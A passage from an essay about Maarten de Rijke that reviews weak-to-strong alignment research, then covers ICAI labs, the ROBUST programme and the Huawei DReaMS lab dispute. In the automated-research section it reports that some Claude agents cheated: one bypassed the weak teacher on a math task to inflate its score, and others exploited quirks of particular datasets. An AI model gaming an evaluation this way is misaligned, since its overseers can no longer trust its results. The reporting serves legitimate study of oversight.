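Other teams found simpler ways to use weak models. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a weak model to judge pairs of answers, whereas MACPO's teachers write answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) transferred the effect of alignment training from a weak model to a stronger one and found that the effect could grow in the process.

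*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) adds a comparison with a student trained on human preferences, which MACPO lacks. A model with 125 million parameters, trained on 30% of the human labels, labelled data for a student with 13 billion. On HH-RLHF, DPO scored 56.9% with human labels and 56.7% with the weak model's labels. Giving more weight to the weak model's more confident labels raised the score to 61.3%. Across all the paper's experiments, this weighting beat human labels by 5% on average. Human preference labels are inconsistent, so training on them does not necessarily produce the best student.

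Much of the later work concerns which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates a label's reliability from the teacher's internal activity, whereas MACPO uses the probability the student assigns to an answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher and the student get different things right. This supports MACPO's use of several different teachers, but it also suggests that as the models learn from each other's answers, they may become more alike and have less to teach each other.

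Theory gives mixed support. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, prove an upper limit on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √disagreement)²

Errors and disagreement here are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.04 and the disagreement between teacher and student is 0.01, the student's error can be as high as 0.09. But earlier work showed that under idealized assumptions the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the disagreement, which would make it at most 0.03. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends that result to other measures of error. Disagreement can therefore mean that the student is correcting its teacher or that it is adding mistakes of its own, and it is hard to tell which without correct labels.

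More data may not help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the correct answer, because the labels are systematically wrong, not just noisy. MACPO changes its labels from round to round, so the proof does not directly cover it. But its mutual training does not correct errors that the teachers and the student share.

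Osooli and colleagues also tested four simpler training procedures on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, looking for cases where the student is confidently wrong while the teacher is unsure. For example, the student might give the better of two answers a 20% chance of being better while the teacher gives it 48%. They call this "blind-spot deception", though they measure only errors and confidence, not intent to deceive. Such cases were most common where the student's scores varied most. Osooli and colleagues did not test MACPO, but its perplexity filter would be vulnerable to the same problem. When a student is confidently wrong, the teacher answer that shares its mistake will tend to have the lowest perplexity, and training will reinforce the mistake.

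By 2026, AI systems were doing this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to use a teacher with half a billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning four earlier methods, not including MACPO. The Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding.

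One of their top methods made no significant difference when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it poorly, but they also note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of particular models and datasets. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually correct. The team detected and disqualified such entries.

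The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on those labels. People supervising a model that surpasses them would have no such score. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and flattery, which also depends on a measure that people trust.

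## The ICAI laboratories, the ROBUST programme and public debate

Most of the click experiments that De Rijke and his co-authors ran used simulated users. Companies and public bodies have real users, which universities mostly lack. ICAI, the network that De Rijke directs, brings universities together with these organisations in joint laboratories. It started in April 2018 and by 2026 counted 59 labs and units, including some that had finished their work.

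### How an ICAI laboratory works

A lab is a five-year partnership between at least one university or other research institute and at least one company, government body or non-profit organisation. Under ICAI's *Lab Principles*, it has a manager, typically an assistant professor, at least five PhD students and at most 25 researchers. PhD contracts last four years, and the fifth year allows for students who start late.

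All the partners contribute money, which pays for the PhD students, the manager and the scientific directors, according to LAB42's *ICAI*, a page for prospective partners. Not every lab fits the template. The Discovery Lab, for example, whose agreement ran to December 2025, had three PhD students and two postdocs. The publisher Elsevier and two universities, the University of Amsterdam and VU Amsterdam, paid for them with government support, according to *The funding is nice but so are the problems and data*.

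The partners also set the research agenda together. In the Discovery Lab, Elsevier's departments proposed projects of 12 to 18 months, and the lab's directors, including De Rijke, chose the ones they found most interesting as research. ICAI reported that each project also had to produce something for the company.

ICAI's principles provide for shared ownership of a lab, but they do not cover patents, delays to publication or who employs the researchers. Labs differ in how they share their results. The OpenGov Lab, which works on search in government documents, plans to release its software and enriched data as open source, according to ICAI. A Huawei-funded lab in Amsterdam gave the company a month to apply for patents before the researchers published.

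De Rijke argues mainly that working with industry produces better evidence. "We test our scientific findings within an industry context," he told the University of Amsterdam in 2023, and he expects "far better validation of the results" because research meets practice sooner. His argument is strong in his own field, since simulated users cannot reveal that a click model is wrong. But the eye-tracking study of carousels did reveal this with fewer than 100 participants, so a corporate partner is not the only way to get such evidence.

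Industry tests also have weaknesses. If a company keeps its data confidential, other researchers cannot repeat the test. Success at one company may also depend on its particular customers. Under ICAI's principles, partners should "ideally" provide data but don't have to, so a lab may get a realistic problem without the real users.

De Rijke has also worked for Ahold Delhaize, the retailer whose sales forecasts he and his co-authors had used to test explanations. The company appointed him vice president for personalization and relevance, to work on search engines, recommender systems and conversational assistants while keeping his chair and his post at ICAI. Amsterdam Data Science's *Maarten de Rijke appointed VP Personalization and Relevance at Ahold Delhaize* is undated and gives no end date for the post, but it mentions support for "economic recovery", which suggests it dates from 2020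 or 2021. The job was part of Kickstart AI, a group of companies that had promised to create joint positions for academics.

Another Ahold Delhaize director, Bart Voorn, sat on ICAI's advisory board in 2020, according to the UvA Informatics Institute's *2020 in the media*. Such ties help researchers reach real users, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a research question came from the university or the company.

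### ROBUST

ROBUST, De Rijke's programme on trustworthy AI, runs for ten years and adds 17 labs to ICAI. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) agreed to support the proposal in 2021, and the consortium announced the final award in 2023.

| | Proposal, 2021 | Award, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | over €95 million | €87.3 million |
| Contribution from NWO | €25 million | €25 million |
| New labs | 17 | 17 |
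| Knowledge institutes | 21 | 17 |
| Companies | 23 | 19 |
| Other partners | 10 | 15 |

The 2021 figures come from the University of Amsterdam, and the list of partners at the time of the award comes from ICAI's *LTP Robust*. The economics ministry provides €7.5 million of the final budget. Companies, knowledge institutes and other partners are to contribute the rest, which is nearly €55 million, or more than 60% of the budget.

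The programme plans 170 PhD posts in two waves of 85, five years apart, or five per lab in each wave. A fifth of the posts are for the social sciences and humanities. Nava Tintarev, who chairs the programme's committee for those fields, argues in Maastricht University's *Artificial Intelligence programme ROBUST receives additional €25 million in funding from NWO* that researchers who study how people adopt technology will improve how others develop algorithms.

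Tintarev also leads the Trustworthy AI for Media (TAIM) lab, where the universities of Maastricht and Amsterdam work with the broadcaster RTL on ways to measure and improve diversity in personalized media. In another lab, AI4MRI, Leiden University and its medical centre work with Philips to speed up MRI scans and to get good images even when patients move slightly. According to Leiden University's *ROBUST AI programme receives 25 million euros from Dutch Research Council*, a group from the governance faculty will study how the new technology changes hospital work.

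The 2021 proposal defined trustworthy AI by its accuracy, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. ICAI's current description adds explainability. Neither list includes fairness, which is surprising given how much of De Rijke's research concerns it. A recommender system could do well on all six qualities and still give a few sellers nearly all the exposure. Fairness enters the programme instead through the United Nations' development goals, which each lab should serve and which include reducing inequality.

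In 2026 ROBUST was between its two waves of recruitment, with the second due around 2028. ICAI listed TAIM and AI4MRI among its labs and marked neither as completed. The ICAI network was still growing, with new labs such as OpenBots, FUSE and the AI Lab for Public Services, though ICAI had marked seven labs as completed, including the Discovery Lab.

### The dispute over Huawei's money

The DReaMS Lab (Dialogues, Reasoning and Multilinguality for Search) was a test of what contract terms can achieve when the partner is controversial. It is not on ICAI's list, but as in ICAI's labs, a company paid university researchers to work on an agreed plan. Professors Frank van Harmelen and Piek Vossen of VU Amsterdam set it up with De Rijke.

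The two universities signed the deal with Huawei Finland in May 2020, and the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* revealed it in August. Huawei was to pay €3.5 million over four years. The Chinese company could no longer use Google on its phones, so it had an interest in better search technology. The researchers wanted search engines that work across languages and ask users what they mean, for example whether someone who types "pizza" wants to bake one or buy one.

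Reports differ on the lab's size. DutchNews' *Amsterdam universities signed deal with controversial tech giant Huawei* (2020) put it at around 100 people, while Times Higher Education and *A derailing social discussion is a risk factor*, in the VU's independent newspaper Ad Valvas, gave nine researchers. The launch statement, Amsterdam Data Science's *VU, UvA and Huawei Launch DREAMS Lab*, specified "up to nine". The budget fits the lower number, since it comes to about €97,000 a year for each of nine researchers but only €8,750 for each of 100 people.

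Two members of parliament for the liberal party VVD, Wiersma and Weverling, sent the cabinet questions the day after the story broke. They asked why the universities were starting a partnership that many European countries avoided, how anyone could be certain that the knowledge would not reach the Chinese government, and whether it would be wiser to stop.

The University of Amsterdam's central works council (UvA COR) objected for a different reason in *DReaMS Lab*. It accepted that the deal was legal and that the university had consulted the intelligence service and the ministries. But it held that Huawei played a part in human rights violations in China, and that working with the company made Huawei look welcome in the West. The council thought this affected the reputation of every researcher at the university, so it wanted a code of conduct and an ethics committee that would give its opinion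 publicly before any such deal. The council had learned of the Huawei deal too late to have a say.

Van Harmelen, the lab's co-director, answered the criticism by describing three safeguards to Times Higher Education. The researchers could publish any result. The universities employed all the staff, who therefore had to follow the Dutch code of conduct for research. All the data stayed on university servers, where Huawei's employees could not access it. The lab would test its methods on search data from Huawei's customers, so in his view data would flow from Huawei to Amsterdam and not the other way.

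The researchers were free to publish, but Van Harmelen told Ad Valvas that they would send each article to Huawei first, and the company would then have a month to apply for a patent. Huawei could delay publication but not block it. Van Harmelen compared this arrangement with the terms that Philips uses.

He also described a dispute over the research plan. Part of the work was on detecting offensive text, and an early list of categories included "cultural conflicts" as well as "violent intent". The researchers found "cultural conflicts" too political, especially in the Chinese context, and had it removed. This speaks well of them, but none of the three safeguards covers such a case. The change depended on the researchers spotting the phrase in a private negotiation, which supports the works council's demand for an outside review.

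The education minister, Ingrid van Engelshoven, replied to parliament in October that the decision lay with the universities because Dutch law makes them autonomous (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2020). Officials had pointed out the risks and urged the universities to weigh them, but the government neither approved nor rejected such agreements. Van Harmelen had described officials as "happy with the measures that we took", but added that the universities had not been asking for permission.

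In addressing whether knowledge could reach the Chinese government, the minister relied on what the universities had told her. She pointed to the freedom to publish, the civilian purpose of the research and the lack of access for Huawei's staff. She did not guarantee that knowledge would not reach the Chinese government, and open publication makes such a guarantee impossible because anyone can read the results. Openness can, however, prevent exclusive use. The works council recognised this and asked whether it was enough to make up for the sponsor's conduct elsewhere.

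The question became more pressing when *The Washington Post* reported that Huawei had tested software for recognising Uighurs, a Muslim minority that China oppresses. In Ad Valvas' *Should one always refuse to partner up with controversial companies?*, Van Harmelen condemned such technology but was not surprised by the report. He argued that the lab worked with Huawei's European branch on something different and might encourage better practice inside the company. He pointed out that universities also work with Shell and ING, despite the legal cases against those companies.

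The comparison shows that refusing every company with a bad record would end many partnerships, but it does not settle which companies to refuse. The hope of influencing Huawei is also hard to reconcile with Van Harmelen's own figures, which put the company's research budget at 15 billion a year. The lab received less than 0.01% of that.

VU Amsterdam's executive board went further, saying that the lab's technology, which was for European languages, could not be used for ethnic profiling. That is plausible for facial recognition but less reassuring about censorship, since a method for filtering text in one language can often be adapted to another. Marijk van der Wende, who studies China's effect on higher education at Utrecht University, had already warned that knowledge about culturally sensitive search might serve "non-civic purposes".

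The lab went ahead. *Het Parool* later ran an opinion piece that discussed it together with Human(e) AI, another Amsterdam research programme, and the University of Amsterdam (2021) responded that Human(e) AI's researchers had no affiliation with the Huawei lab. The works council had predicted this kind of damage to uninvolved colleagues. *Dreams Lab* (2022), a case study in the journal *European Security*, treats the dispute as an example of how rivalry between the United States and China affects science. It traces how "knowledge security", the effort to prevent espionage and unwanted transfers of knowledge, became a concern in European research policy.

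Van Harmelen and the VU's board, rather than De Rijke, defend the deal in all this coverage. According to a summary of an *NRC* article on the screening of foreign researchers, in the UvA Informatics Institute's *2025 in the media*, De Rijke had called around in The Hague beforehand to ask whether his university could do business with "the controversial company", evidently Huawei. This shows that he checked with the government first, but not how he weighed the ethical objections.

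### His views on bias, fear and policy

In June 2016, four years before the Huawei deal, De Rijke and the computer scientist David Graus wrote an opinion piece for *NRC* titled *Wij zijn racisten, en daarom Google ook* ("We are racists, and therefore so is Google"). De Rijke and Graus (2016) told readers not to complain to Google about prejudiced search results, arguing that the results reflect us.

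This is largely true. A search engine that learns from what people write and click on can pick up their prejudices even if none of its engineers share them. Changing the engine would not remove people's prejudices.

Critics of search engines reject the comparison with a mirror, though they were not replying to De Rijke and Graus. The American scholar Safiya Noble argues in *Algorithms of Oppression* that search "does not merely present pages but structures knowledge" (quoted in LSE's *Book Review*, 2019). Writing in Time, she points out that a company such as Google can also rank results to favour its own business. In *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) look for ethical harm in the basic components of software, which some analysts had considered too complex for such criticism.

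The research on fair ranking supports the critics' point about amplification, because a fixed order can exaggerate small differences that a lottery would keep small. Even if a prejudice comes from society, the designer chooses how strongly the ranking magnifies it. De Rijke co-authored much of this research after 2016, but that alone doesn't show that he changed his mind about Google.

In his University of Amsterdam profile, from around 2018, de Rijke discussed the fear that robots will take over and people will lose their autonomy and values. He said the people who hold this fear are "right about that", but his explanation was milder. He argued that people have handed skills over to tools since they made the first one, and that satellite navigation has already replaced map reading. He expected many more cognitive skills to follow.

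He then raised a fear he thought nobody voices: "aren't we doing far too little?" He argued that if fear holds researchers back, they will miss solutions to social problems that are already in view. He did not want progress for its own sake, and he accepted that people will always misuse some inventions. He proposed educating people and understanding the technology well enough to intervene when necessary.

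This works best for technologies whose harms appear gradually, which leaves time to understand them and step in. It is weaker where the first serious failure could be very large or hard to reverse. De Rijke did not discuss that case in the interview, and his examples, such as navigation and reading medical images, involve gradual harms.

His policy statements mostly concern people and cooperation. In September 2020 he argued in the magazine *Computable* that it was important to lift the cap on student numbers for the AI bachelor's degree. When ROBUST won its grant in 2023, he called AI "a systemic technology that touches all aspects of society" and argued that responsibility for its use should therefore be widely shared. He wanted small companies and regional organisations to take part as well as large firms.

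Dutch media have continued to ask for his comments. *Het Financieele Dagblad* quoted him on Elon Musk's Twitter policy in July 2023, according to the UvA Informatics Institute. In January 2025 the newspaper asked him about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, then ran a long interview with him covering the state of AI in the Netherlands. He appeared in a podcast on AI, power and mediocrity that June, and in January 2026 the newspaper consulted him again for an article on DeepSeek a year later.

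The institute's lists record the subjects of these appearances but not what he argued, so they do not establish his views on regulation, Dutch investment in AI or severe risks from AI. He worked on aligning strong models in MACPO, but that does not show how dangerous he thinks they are. In April 2026 the magazine *Quest* asked him whether people should be afraid of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, according to the UvA Informatics Institute's *Informatics Institute in the media*.
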